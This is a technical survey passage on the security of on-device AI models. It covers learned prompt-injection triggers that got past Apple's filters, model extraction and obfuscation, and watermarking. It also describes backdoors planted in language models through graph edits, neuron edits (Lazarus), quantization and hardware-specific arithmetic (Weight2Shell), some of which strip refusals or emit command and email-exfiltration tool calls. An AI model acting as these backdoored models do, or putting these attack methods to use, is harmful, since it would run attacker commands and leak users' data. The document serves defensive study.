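Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a token slightly as they could a pixel's brightness. The attacker can still use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens are worth trying. They then test some of the best candidates on the model, keep the most effective, and repeat.

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) used this approach in *Neural Exec* for prompt injection, in which text inside a document or web page causes a model to abandon the user's task and follow an attacker's instruction. Their program searched for strings, called triggers, that make a model treat the accompanying text as an instruction. They tested the triggers on four openly available models with between 7 and 47 billion weights. The learned triggers were 200% to 500% more effective than handwritten ones and succeeded about 95%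 of the time on Llama 3. The Llama 3 model they used, with 8 billion weights, is small enough for some phones and laptops, so white-box access can strengthen attacks on models of that size too.

A trigger of this type also worked on Apple's built-in language model. *Rotten Apples*, a technical account from RSAC, the company that runs the RSA Conference on computer security, considers an app that passes emails, web pages or PDFs to the model. An attacker who controls part of that text tries to make the app display harmful output. Apple appears to filter both the model's input and its output, and a request fails if either filter detects unsafe content. RSAC's researchers combined a learned trigger with a method of disguising text so that the filters failed to recognise it.

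RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports 100 tests of the attack. Each prompt combined a randomly chosen task, a string the researchers had written to be offensive or harmful, and an ordinary paragraph from Wikipedia. The model produced the forbidden text in 76% of the tests, though chance alone could move that result by about eight percentage points either way. According to the paper, an attacker could also manipulate any data or functions available to the affected app, such as fitness records, but the tests did not measure this.

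RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC had seen no sign of anyone using the attack in practice. It estimated that 100,000 to 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps, but it based this on App Store reviews and the assumption that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

The attack needed only queries, which RSAC sent to Apple's model through the operating system, as an ordinary app would. Making the trigger required the weights of some model, because the method in *Neural Exec* computes gradients. Pasquini worked on both studies, but RSAC's account doesn't name the model used to make this trigger. RSAC also writes that, as far as it could determine, users and apps cannot directly access the plaintext weights of Apple's model.

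The researchers may have developed the trigger on an open model and transferred it to Apple's. Pasquini and colleagues had already studied transfer to models whose weights they did not have. But according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the company also offered members of its developer programme a toolkit for version 26 of its operating systems that includes base-model files. Developers use it to train an adapter, about 160 MB of additional weights that specialise the model while leaving the original weights unchanged. Training an adapter passes gradients back through the base model, so a developer with this toolkit could in principle have computed gradients for an attack as well.

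The toolkit doesn't show how RSAC made its trigger, but with it, access to Apple's model did not necessarily require extracting the model from a phone. RSAC's result is therefore poor evidence of the harm caused by stolen weights, but better evidence that restricting access to the weights on the device doesn't protect a language model from a hostile document. Apple has since ended access through the toolkit for new systems, and the toolkit's last release does not work with version 27 or later.

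### Losing control of a copy

Apple keeps considerable control over its model even though the model runs on other people's devices. RSAC points out that the operating system can decide how apps communicate with the model, enforce policies, monitor the model's behaviour and try to prevent misuse. An extracted copy running on another computer is not subject to any of these controls. The filters that RSAC had to get past are separate from the model, so the copy runs without them unless the person running it adds filters.

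The developer can't repair the copy either. Apple's protections against the RSAC attack reached devices through a system update 160 days after the report. RSAC doesn't say whether Apple changed the model, the filters or both, but neither change would reach a copy outside Apple's system.

When an on-device model is copied, its developer loses the ability to replace a faulty model and impose limits on every app that uses it. This matters more than losing the ability to monitor use, which is a smaller loss than for a cloud model because the developer may already see little of how an on-device model is used. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, can also weaken a copied model's refusals. Apple tells developers to evaluate the AI safety of every adapter they train.

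A competitor who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training the model and can adapt it to a new product. If the original developer can read the competitor's file, it could detect the copying with the comparison that Huang and Chen used to identify an app's public parent model, provided fine-tuning left most of the weights unchanged. This would help the developer make a claim against the competitor, but it wouldn't remove the copies already in circulation.

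The commercial damage from a stolen model depends on what the competitor could have used instead. If a free model of the same size does the job equally well, stealing one saves the competitor little. Theft costs the developer most when the model has a capability that free alternatives lack, perhaps because its training used private data or a large amount of human labour.

### When the developer publishes the weights

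The free alternatives are good enough for major companies to use in demonstrations. Apple has published instructions for running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a Mac at about 33 tokens per second, using weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Google releases the weights of its Gemma models, and ANEMLL, an independent project for running language models on Apple's neural processors, offers converted copies of Gemma 3 in sizes from 270 million to 4 billion weights. Encrypting an unmodified Gemma model in an app does not keep its weights from competitors, who can download them from public sources.

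Publishing the weights means accepting these losses of control from the start, and anyone can then compute gradients without breaking into a phone. In return, researchers can look for weaknesses without extracting the model first, and app developers can test the model before relying on it.

Secrecy can still have some value for a private model built on a public one. Google's Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, so an attacker could develop a prompt on the public model and try it on the private one. *Smart App Attack* describes a similar method, in which researchers used public models to attack image classifiers retrained from them. None of the studies above tested this on Gemini Nano 4, and the success rate would depend on how much Google's additional training changed the model. A developer might also publish the language model but keep a separate safety filter secret, because access to a classifier's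 weights makes it much easier to find inputs it will misclassify, as SafetyCore shows. But RSAC got past Apple's filters without any reported access to their weights, so secrecy is not enough to protect a filter.

Integrity matters whether or not the weights are public. Huang and colleagues distinguish a loss of confidentiality, which lets others reuse a model, from a loss of integrity, which causes the phone to run an altered one. Gemma's weights are public, for example, but the user of an app built on it still has reason to care if someone edits the app's copy to change its answers. Public weights may even help an attacker, who can prepare and test the altered version without extracting anything.

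Public weights also make it easier to check for tampering. If an app contains Google's original file, anyone can compare its hash with that of the official release. Converting the model to another format changes the file, so a third party's converted copy won't match the official hash even if nobody tampered with it. A developer can repeat the conversion or compare the two models' outputs, although testing a sample of prompts can miss a change that affects only the response to a particular phrase. If the weights are secret, outsiders have no official copy to compare and have to rely on the developer's signature and on the phone checking it.

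## Hiding, locking and watermarking the model in software

To keep an on-device model private, a developer can make it hard to read (obfuscation), make it useless outside the original app (locking), or give it a secret mark that identifies stolen copies (watermarking). These protections change only the model, the app or the inference engine, so they work on ordinary phones. The main research tools target LiteRT, and nearly all the published tests used small image models. In a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences address model theft. No defence paper addressed adversarial inputs, which about a third of the attack papers study.

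### Disguising the model file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) makes five changes to a LiteRT model. An inference engine normally uses a layer's type, such as "Conv2D" for a convolution, to find the code for that layer. ModelObfuscator gives each layer its own meaningless name, such as "Tozwyu", and builds a modified engine that maps the name to the right code. It also moves the weights from the model file into the engine's compiled code. The other three changes falsify the model's structure by listing wrong output sizes, nonexistent connections and extra layers. The modified engine ignores these false entries, so the predictions stay the same.

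The researchers tested the tool on ten vision models, two of them from real Android apps. Three public converters and a file parser could each read nine or ten of the original models but none of the obfuscated ones. The comparison method from *Smart App Attack* matched eight of the ten original models to public models but failed after obfuscation. By itself, moving the weights reduced the matches from eight to two, while each of the other changes alone left all eight.

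Obfuscation added about 1% to the running time and 20% to memory use. The model file shrank to a few kilobytes, but across the ten models the engine grew by 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as the file shrank, so the total size increased by 3.2 to 59.8 MB. If the same ratio applied to a 1.5 GB language model, the app would grow by 0.9 to 1.8 GB.

False layers also hide the structure of a large network less well. Adding 30 layers and 30 false connections lowered the average structural similarity to the original models to 0.67, where 1 means identical. For MiDaS, the largest model tested, the similarity was still 0.92.

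### Watching the disguised model run

All of these tests used tools that read the stored file. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked the same kind of obfuscation while the model was running. Mingyi Zhou, the first author of both papers, was partly attacking his own earlier work.

The attack tool, DLModelExplorer, uses the meaningless names to find each layer's code, just as the engine does. It inserts monitoring code that saves each layer's weights when the engine prepares them for use. To find the false layers, it replaces one layer's calculation at a time with a step that copies the input to the output. If the model's final answer doesn't change, the layer was false. The tool then works out what each real layer does from the sizes of its inputs and outputs, or by trying known operations until one gives the same result. It recovered 98.76% of the weights in 5 to 20 minutes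 per model.

DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, keeps the true weights out of the running calculation as well. If one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 2, an input of 5 becomes 15 and then 30. DynaMO might halve the first weight to 1.5 and double the second to 4. The intermediate value is then 7.5, but the answer is still 30. If the engine undid the halving in a separate step, an attacker could read the multiplier from that step. DynaMO avoids this by building the correction into the weights of a randomly chosen later layer.

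Many networks also have a step called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and may cap large ones. Multiplying by a positive number a before an uncapped ReLU has the same effect as multiplying afterwards. With a cap of β, DynaMO uses multipliers between 0 and 1 and applies the cap again after the correction:

ReLU_β((1/a) × ReLU_β(a × x)) = ReLU_β(x)

With a cap of 6, a multiplier of 0.5 and a value of 8, the first ReLU receives 4 and leaves it unchanged. The correction restores 8, and the second ReLU reduces it to 6, as in the original network. DynaMO often places the correction in one of the extra layers. These layers now contribute to the answer, so the attacker can no longer find them by switching them off.

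The table compares the attack's average results on the same ten vision models.

| What the attack recovered | Earlier obfuscation | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights matching the originals | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Layers correctly classified as real or extra | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Operations correctly identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |

DynaMO increased average memory use by 28.1%, from 58.4 MB for the unprotected models to 74.8 MB. Most of the increase came from the older techniques it builds on, which already required 72.8 MB. On a Xiaomi phone, the protected models took about 1% longer to run than the unprotected ones.

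The test behind the drop to 52.52% counted weights as recovered only if they matched the originals to within 0.0001, but a thief can use the altered weights instead. In the example above, someone who copies the altered weights, 1.5 and 4, has a model that turns 5 into 30 just as the original does. Because the two versions compute the same function, they also have the same gradients with respect to the input. Copying the whole altered network should therefore be enough both to reuse the model and to prepare white-box attacks, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Their results show that DynaMO defeats one extraction tool and hides the original values, but not that it prevents theft.

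DynaMO would also need new rules for many language models. Its published rules cover linear layers and ReLU, but many language models use smoother functions for which halving the input does not halve the output.

### Replacing the model file with a program

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that replaces a LiteRT model file with a C++ program that performs only that model's calculations. LiteRT contains several versions of each operation for different processors and number formats, and the tool copies the version the model would use on the target device. Some settings depend on the device's state and aren't in the model file, so CustomDLCoder tries the possible combinations until the program's outputs match the original model's on 100 random inputs.

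The researchers converted ten vision models and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. All 11 programs gave the same outputs as the originals, but not every conversion method in the study was this accurate. The largest error for GPT-2 was about 0.0003 with the TVM compiler and 4.6 with ONNX Runtime, a widely used engine.

Unlike the other obfuscation tools, CustomDLCoder made the models run faster and use less memory. On the phone, it reduced the average running time by 24.3% and memory use by 36.0%, because the program no longer had to interpret a model file or carry code for other models. GPT-2's time per input fell from 530 to 392 milliseconds. That figure is for single inputs, so it doesn't show how fast a phone would generate a long answer.

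A keyword search found all 11 models in their original form but none of the generated programs, and the tools for reading model files had no file to read. The GPT-2 result is therefore some evidence that this method can hide a language model from a large-scale search of app packages. But none of these attacks involved observing the program as it ran. NeuroDeX has recovered vision models from programs made by other compilers, partly by reading the programs' memory, though it was not tested on CustomDLCoder's output. Zhou and colleagues suggest also obfuscating the generated code, which would slow such an analysis.

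Even the largest version of GPT-2 has half as many weights as a 3-billion-weight phone model. A developer using CustomDLCoder for a current model would have to fit far more data into the program, and would probably have to ship a new program whenever the weights changed.

A protected model must still give authorised users the right answer. Huang and colleagues identify this as the common limit of obfuscation, because the hidden parts must combine on the phone to compute the original function. The phone's owner can observe that computation, or call the protected code from another program without changing it. An attacker can also train an imitation from the model's answers alone, and the ModelObfuscator paper acknowledges that its method does not prevent this. Obfuscation is most useful against an attacker who wants to search thousands of apps with little effort on each.

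### Tying the model to its app

MMGuard, a tool by Hua and colleagues, adds mutual authentication between an Android app and its model. According to Huang and colleagues, it changes both the model and the inference engine. Selected layers receive an additional input that depends on a key, and the engine needs the correct key to recover those layers' weights. The app generates the key from its signature and information about its owner. If a thief copies only the model file, the model gives poor answers. At start-up, MMGuard also computes the model's hash and stops the app if the file has changed.

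The automatic version worked on 37 of 43 apps, and most of the failures involved models or operations that MMGuard didn't support. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time, an increase of 50% to 69%. The survey names no language model among those tested. The delay would probably be longer for a language model, since computing a hash requires reading the whole file.

The hash check works well if an attacker can replace the model file but not the app's code. An attacker who can edit the code can remove the instruction that compares the hashes, or replace the expected hash with that of the altered model. They can work on their own phone for as long as they need, restarting the app to test each change. Obfuscating the code makes the check harder to find, but the phone still has to run it.

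Removing the key is harder, because the weights are wrong without it. But the genuine app has to generate the key and recover the weights every time it starts, so the phone's owner can copy either from memory, as with an encrypted model. If the engine doesn't check the signature information with the operating system, an altered app could also supply the original information, which anyone can read from the published package.

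A server could withhold the key until the device proves through attestation that it is running the genuine app. This would prevent some altered apps from obtaining the key, but the app would need a network connection at least once. The weights would still be in ordinary memory afterwards.

### Marking the model so that the owner can recognise it

A watermark can help the owner prove that a model was stolen, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The owner trains or edits the model to give a particular answer to inputs that contain a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. The square shouldn't affect an unrelated model's answer. The watermark is a backdoor, so anyone who discovers the trigger can use it to make the app give a wrong answer.

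Developers usually add a watermark during training. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets an app store add one to a finished app without the developer's training data. The tool extracts the LiteRT model, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new values for some of the weights, and puts the marked model back into the app. LiteRT models can't be trained directly, so THEMIS calculates the changes by running inputs forward through the network. For these inputs, it can collect suitable images from the internet if the app includes a list of the model's labels. Otherwise, it generates substitutes from a public dataset.

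The researchers tested THEMIS on three image networks with four datasets, covering clothing, everyday objects, traffic signs and house numbers. In every case, the watermark's trigger produced the secret answer more than 80% of the time. They also tried the tool on 403 apps from Google Play and marked the models in 327 of them (81.14%). The tool failed on apps that resisted repackaging or used an unfamiliar decryption method.

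In their survey, Huang and colleagues report that the watermark can also reduce accuracy for honest users, by up to 12.76% on ordinary inputs when label data are missing. This is not an independent assessment, because Yujin Huang is the first author of both the survey and the THEMIS paper. A loss of that size would be hard to accept in an app for recognising skin cancer, one of the successful uses listed in the THEMIS paper.

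The store tests a suspected copy by sending it trigger images and counting how many get the secret answer. The test doesn't require access to the weights, so it can work even if the thief has encrypted the model. Suppose the store uses 20 trigger images and an unrelated model would give the secret answer to each one 10% of the time. The unrelated model would then have about a 6 in 100 million chance of 12 or more matches. A copy whose watermark works 80% of the time would reach 12 matches in about 99% of tests. This calculation assumes that the images give independent results, so the store should also check that unrelated models don't respond to the trigger.

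A thief can weaken this evidence without knowing the trigger. Converting the model to another format may alter small differences in its outputs that the watermark depends on. If the watermark then worked only 30% of the time, the copy would reach 12 matches in about 0.5% of tests. The store could compensate by using more images, because 30% is still well above 10%.

Changes to the surrounding app are harder to overcome. The thief's app can blur or crop photographs before the model receives them, which may remove the square. It can also combine several labels into one message, such as "see a doctor", so the secret answer looks the same as an ordinary one. The legitimate features still work, but the store can no longer tell which label the model produced.

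The THEMIS paper argues that the first watermark would remain detectable if a thief added a second. That would not by itself settle who owned the model, since both parties could demonstrate a secret trigger. A dated record held by the app store would help establish ownership.

THEMIS has no published result for a language model. An equivalent watermark could be a secret phrase that produces a particular reply, but a thief might be able to hide it and keep the model useful by training the model further, adding instructions to every prompt or filtering the replies.

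### What platforms offer developers

Phone platforms protect a developer's own model mainly through the encryption services in Apple's Core ML and Samsung's Knox. These services work well with obfuscation, because an obfuscated model remains hard to interpret after the app decrypts it.

Decryption time is less certain for language models. At the speed that Nayan and colleagues measured for a 1 MB file, decrypting a 1.5 GB model would take 30 seconds. This estimate is probably too high because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time for a small file.

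MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework, includes an obfuscation tool. The DynaMO paper by Zhou and colleagues explains that the tool changes the model's calculation and requires the app to supply an extra value to restore the correct calculation. An attacker can find that value by unpacking the app and following its function calls.

Google's LiteRT format offers a weaker barrier. It restricts editing and gradients, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Google's concern about attacks, but REOM and THEMIS got around these restrictions. According to the THEMIS paper, developers have no ready-made software kit for watermarking on-device models.

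*LLM for Mobile* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) listed better defences for on-device language models among six priorities for future research. For now, a developer can avoid shipping a private model by using the phone's built-in one. The app then contains no weights to steal, though a competitor may still be able to copy the developer's prompts from the app's package.

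## Altered models in repackaged applications

A repackaged app is a genuine app that someone other than its developer has unpacked, altered, signed again and redistributed. Repackaging suits an attacker who wants other people to run a changed version of the model, rather than one who wants to extract the model for their own use. Most measurements of these attacks come from image models in Android apps. For language models, the evidence is mainly demonstrations from 2026, run on computers rather than phones.

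### How the altered app reaches a victim

The attacker unpacks a copy of the genuine package, changes the model or some of the code, and repacks the files. The changes invalidate the developer's digital signature, and the attacker can't make a new one without the developer's private key. Android refuses to install unsigned apps, so the attacker signs the altered package with their own key.

Android accepts the attacker's key on a first installation because it doesn't require a recognised authority to vouch for the signer. But if the phone already has an app with the same package name, Android installs the new version only if it is signed with the developer's key, so the altered app can't silently replace the genuine one. The victim must either never have installed the genuine app or delete it first, which usually deletes its data too. An attacker can avoid the conflict by changing the package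 name, but the genuine app then stays on the phone and the victim has to open the altered one instead.

The victim also has to find the altered app, perhaps through a link or an unofficial store, and allow the phone to install apps from that source. iPhones are more restrictive and normally run only apps signed with a certificate from Apple. An attacker would have to get the altered app through Apple's review, misuse someone's certificate or target jailbroken phones.

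An attacker who steals the developer's signing key faces none of these obstacles and could send the altered model to existing users as a routine update. The app's signature also doesn't cover a model that the app downloads later. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to replace such a model. An attacker can intercept the download, or use a malicious app to overwrite the file if the genuine app keeps it in shared storage. A properly encrypted connection would prevent the interception, and private storage would prevent the overwriting.

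### Changing the input instead of the model

An attacker can change an app's answers without touching the model file. An image app has to resize, rotate and rescale a photograph before the model can use it, and *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) attacks this preparation step. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack inserts code into a repackaged app that interferes with resizing, rotation or colour values, which makes the model less accurate and can slow it down. Suppose a model takes colour values between 0 and 1, so the app divides the usual 0 to 255 values by 255. A value of 128 should reach the model as about 0.5. If the altered code skips the division, the model receives 128 and its answer is likely to be useless.

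Sang and colleagues found that 261 of 320 apps using Google's ML Kit (81.56%) were vulnerable to the attack. Checking the model's hash would not have helped, because the attack doesn't change the file.

In a language-model app, the equivalent step is assembling the prompt. The app usually adds its own instructions to the user's text, and someone who repackages the app can rewrite those instructions in ordinary words. This should work even if the app uses the phone's built-in model, because the app controls what it sends to the model and what it shows the user, even though it can't alter the model itself.

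### Adding a branch to the graph

Attackers usually train a backdoor into a model's weights. DeepPayload instead edits the computation graph of a finished model, adding a second path from the input to the output. This path shrinks the image to 160 × 160 pixels and passes it to a trigger detector, a small network of 30,625 weights that the attacker trained beforehand. A selector then outputs the attacker's answer if the detector finds the trigger, and the original model's answer otherwise.

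The graph has no "if" instruction, so the selector uses arithmetic:

output = m × a + (1 − m) × b

In this formula, a is the attacker's answer, b is the original one, and m is 1 if the detector's score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a photograph a score of 0.10 for "dog" and the attacker wants 0.99. With the trigger, the output is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.99. Without it, the output is 0 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. The attacker can do this without the original training data and without understanding how the network computes its outputs.

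Li and colleagues tested three triggers: an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask. They trained the detectors by blending a few photographs of each trigger into public images, then tested them on photographs from 30 volunteers. The 93.5% success rate they report is the detector's overall accuracy for the easiest trigger, which also counts ordinary photographs that the detector correctly ignored. The detectors recognised the icon in 89.3% of the photographs that contained it, the mask in 73.2% and the handwritten letter in 58.1%.

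Adding the branch to five image networks slowed each by less than 2 milliseconds and reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues then ran an automated version of the attack on 116 apps from Google Play. They counted an attack as successful if the app still ran normally with the altered model, which happened in 54 apps (46.6%). This count does not measure how reliably a trigger would work in each app.

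Another 34 apps resisted repackaging, for example by checking their own signature at run time and crashing if it had changed. The remaining 28 failures came from file formats and inputs that the tool didn't support, but an attacker could add support for them with more programming. The attack worked on 66% of the apps that didn't resist repackaging. It probably did worse than the attack by Sang and colleagues partly because DeepPayload has to decode and rebuild the model, though the two studies used different sets of apps.

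DeepPayload's detector works only on images, but graph edits can also plant a backdoor in a language model. In *ShadowLogic*, an edited graph removes the model's safeguards when the prompt starts with a chosen phrase.

Anyone who compares the altered graph with the original can see an added branch. Huang and colleagues describe another attack on phone models, BARWM, that leaves the structure unchanged. It rebuilds the model in a trainable form and adjusts the weights so that the model responds to a pattern that is invisible to people and differs from image to image.

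### Hiding a program in the weights

*MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) hides ordinary malware in a model's weights. A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent, which sets the approximate size, and 23 for the remaining digits. Overwriting the last byte changes the weight by at most 0.003%, and overwriting the last two changes it by less than 1%. Overwriting three also affects the exponent and can make the weight nearly four times larger or smaller. The tool therefore uses as few bytes per weight as it can and, where possible, layers in which few neurons are active.

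In one test, Hua and colleagues hid a 2.09 MB program in a 4.73 MB model. Using one byte from every weight would have provided only about 1.2 MB, so they must have overwritten at least two bytes in many of the weights. Even so, the model lost just 0.4% of its accuracy and took 11 milliseconds longer to run. In their worked example of capacity, however, they mistakenly multiply the weight counts of two layers (192 and 1,600) instead of adding them, which gives 921,600 bytes rather than 5,376.

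The hidden program can't start by itself because an inference engine treats the weights only as numbers, so Hua and colleagues also altered the engine inside the app. When a backdoor based on DeepPayload detects its trigger, the engine collects the program's bytes, checks that they are intact and runs the program. An attacker who can replace the model but not the app's code can't use this method.

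The researchers tested seven models, mainly convolutional image networks, with seven malware samples. In a real app, the hidden malware could download files, read text messages and take screenshots. The attack worked on 24 of 58 Google Play apps (41%), and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, flagged none of the altered apps. Antivirus products rely partly on recognising files they have seen before, and the altered apps were new, so the result doesn't show how long the malware would go undetected once the apps were distributed. The code that unpacks and runs the malware also remains in the app, where a scanner could look for it.

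The method would need changes for a typical language model on a phone, because 4-bit weights have no spare bytes at the end. Space would not be a problem, since a 2.09 MB program is 0.14% of a 1.5 GB model file.

### Editing the weights to change the answers

TYPHON changes a model's behaviour by rewriting selected weights. Huang and colleagues describe it as the first practical attack of its type on phone models. Like the watermarking tool THEMIS, it calculates the new values without training. The edits can make the model less accurate or create a backdoor, while answers to ordinary inputs stay useful. The difficult part is finding the weights that matter without gradients.

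Microsoft's Lazarus is a similar attack on language models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that editing fewer than 10 neurons was enough to plant a backdoor without retraining. A neuron is one small unit of the network with its own weights. The attack uses neurons that are almost never active in normal use. The researchers rewrote some of them to recognise a trigger and others to force particular tokens into the output. Each of the latter can force one token, so several in sequence can produce a command.

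TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos edited 10 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that operates a computer's command line. He then asked the model to repair a server program. It worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it produced an instruction to download and run an outside script.

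Lazarus shows much better than the 16-byte change to a tiny Apple model how small an edit to a language model can be. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, so ten neurons hold about 0.0015% of the model. Someone altering the model in a phone app would have less freedom, because 4-bit weights allow only coarse changes unless the attacker also changes the scale.

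### A backdoor that appears after quantization

An attacker can also publish a full-precision model that passes every test and becomes harmful when a developer quantizes it for a phone. Ma and colleagues designed such an attack for on-device models, according to Huang and colleagues. Errors from converting the weights to 8-bit whole numbers activate the model's backdoor.

In a simplified version with three weights, the trigger makes the model add up 0.26, 0.26 and −0.54, and the backdoor activates if the total is above zero. At full precision, the total is −0.02, so the backdoor stays inactive. Rounding with a scale of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.3, 0.3 and −0.5, which total 0.1, so the backdoor activates. Rounding errors are normally random and mostly cancel out, but the attacker has chosen these weights so that the errors add up. Eight-bit steps are finer than in this example, but a real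 network has many more weights that contribute errors.

The attack also works in principle on language models. A model can behave well at full precision but write insecure code or promote a particular brand after quantization. The attacker doesn't have to repackage anything, because the developer quantizes the model, puts it in the genuine app and signs it. The developer can catch the problem only by testing the quantized file that users will receive, and may still miss it without knowing the trigger.

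### The same weights on different hardware

The same model file may behave differently on users' devices than on other hardware. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a language model whose behaviour depends on the processor. The researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Calculator app opened when the model ran on a Mac, but Codex only replied politely when the model ran on a remote server with an NVIDIA A100 processor. The weight files had the same hash, and the model contained no check for the type of device.

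The difference came from extremely small numbers. The weights used bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the smallest number of normal precision is 2⁻¹²⁶. The format can also represent smaller numbers, called subnormals, down to 2⁻¹³³. CertiK doubled 4,096 values, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or its negative. The A100 always returned the correct result, 2⁻¹²⁹ with the same sign, but the Mac, which had an M5 Max chip, always returned zero.

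This difference can act as a switch inside a model. In many language models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. If the gate has a tiny value on the A100 and is zero on the Mac, the neuron contributes only on the A100. Later steps can enlarge the tiny value, but zero stays zero when multiplied. CertiK trained a model so that these gates changed its answer. To get the Calculator result, the researchers first trained the model to request the tool, then trained the gate to suppress the request. The gate suppressed the request on the A100 but not on the Mac.

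In a separate experiment, the harmful behaviour appeared on the A100 instead. Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports that CertiK altered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. The original refused all 20 of the researchers' test requests on both the Mac and the A100. The altered version still refused on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained standard refusal wording. On another 18 requests, 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100 showed signs of refusal. The automatic test looked only for refusal phrases, so it doesn't show whether the model gave useful answers to the forbidden requests.

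CertiK used the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 for the Calculator test. The two machines still behaved differently when the researchers switched to other inference engines, MLX-LM on Apple hardware and vLLM on NVIDIA's, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one program. The result applies most directly to laptops and may not carry over to phones, because 7 billion weights take 14 GB at 16 bits, too much for most phones, and a quantized version would use different arithmetic.

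Developers commonly test models on NVIDIA servers before shipping them to other hardware, so a backdoor of this type could pass the tests and then activate on customers' hardware. CertiK recommends testing on the hardware where the model will run, and again whenever the hardware, driver or inference engine changes. On Android, that could mean testing many combinations of chip and driver.

### When the model can use tools

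The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) notes that the consequences depend on what the agent has permission to do. A language model produces only text, but an agent treats some of that text as tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, send a message or open a file. An altered model in a summarising app can mislead the user, and one with access to email can also send the user's data to someone else. The sandbox won't prevent this if the user has given the app permission to send email.

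In another Microsoft experiment, with the Institute of Science Tokyo, researchers trained a model with a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length (Help Net Security, *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, 2026). A user can therefore trigger it in a long conversation without typing anything unusual. Once the conversation passed 700 tokens, the model produced a call to a fake email function, with the conversation as the message, in 75% of trials. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and its reliability depends on the model and how the program handles tool calls.

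As few as 90 poisoned training examples could create the backdoor. It still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, so a developer can't rely on fine-tuning to clean a model from an untrusted source. For agents that run code, Microsoft recommends minimal permissions, an isolated environment, restricted network access and human approval for important actions. These measures also help if the backdoor goes undetected.

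### Fake AI apps and altered models

A malicious app with a famous chatbot's name and icon may contain no model at all. The brand alone can persuade people to install ordinary malware, pay for a worthless subscription or enter a password. Finding a fake AI app is therefore not evidence that someone altered an on-device model. To establish that, an investigator would have to find a model in the malicious package, compare it with the genuine one and show that the differences change the model's answers or hide a program.

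Researchers made all the altered models described above for their own tests, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft had not observed attackers using Lazarus. Most criminals who repackage an app don't need to alter its model to read what the user types, because their code already runs inside the app. Altering the model makes more sense if the attacker wants harmful answers to look like ordinary mistakes, or can access only the model file. It could also help if stores and antivirus products examine an app's code closely but ignore its weights.

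### Looking for changes in the file

The most reliable way to detect an altered model is to compare it with the original, which Microsoft recommends doing before deployment and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Advanced AI agents could find suspicious edits without the original, but Microsoft considers the comparison necessary for reliable detection. When an app has been repackaged, the genuine app is usually available for comparison, but there may be no clean original if the attacker poisoned the model before the developer obtained it.

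Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for finding models poisoned during training. The scanner extracts text that the model memorised during the poisoning, which may include the trigger, and then checks whether suspicious phrases produce unusual patterns inside the model. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner needs the model files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. It may miss a Lazarus edit, because that involves no training and so leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

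### What signatures and attestation prove

Platform checks mostly identify the app, its signer or the device. They cover the model only if it is part of what they check.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish about the model |
|---|---|---|
| App signature | The package hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it | That the model was safe when the developer signed it, or that a later download is genuine |
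| Store review | The app passed the store's examination | That the model has no backdoor with an unknown trigger |
| Google's Play Integrity | The app matches a version from Google Play, and the device passes Google's checks | That a separately downloaded model is genuine |
| Apple's App Attest | A key belongs to an instance of the developer's app on a genuine Apple device | Which model file the app has loaded |
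| Android developer verification | A developer with a confirmed identity has registered the app | That the developer, or the model, is trustworthy |

The attestation services Play Integrity and App Attest work best when the app depends on a server that can refuse service. An altered app with a different signature should fail the attestation check. But an app that runs its model entirely on the phone may not need a server, so an attacker can remove the check without breaking the app.

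Google announced in August 2025 that certified Android devices would require apps to come from developers with confirmed identities, including apps distributed outside Google Play. It planned to introduce this developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend it to other countries from 2027. The requirement makes it harder to distribute repackaged apps anonymously and easier to block a known offender. However, it doesn't involve testing the model, and an attacker could use a stolen or borrowed identity. Malware installed before the phone is sold can also avoid checks made at installation.

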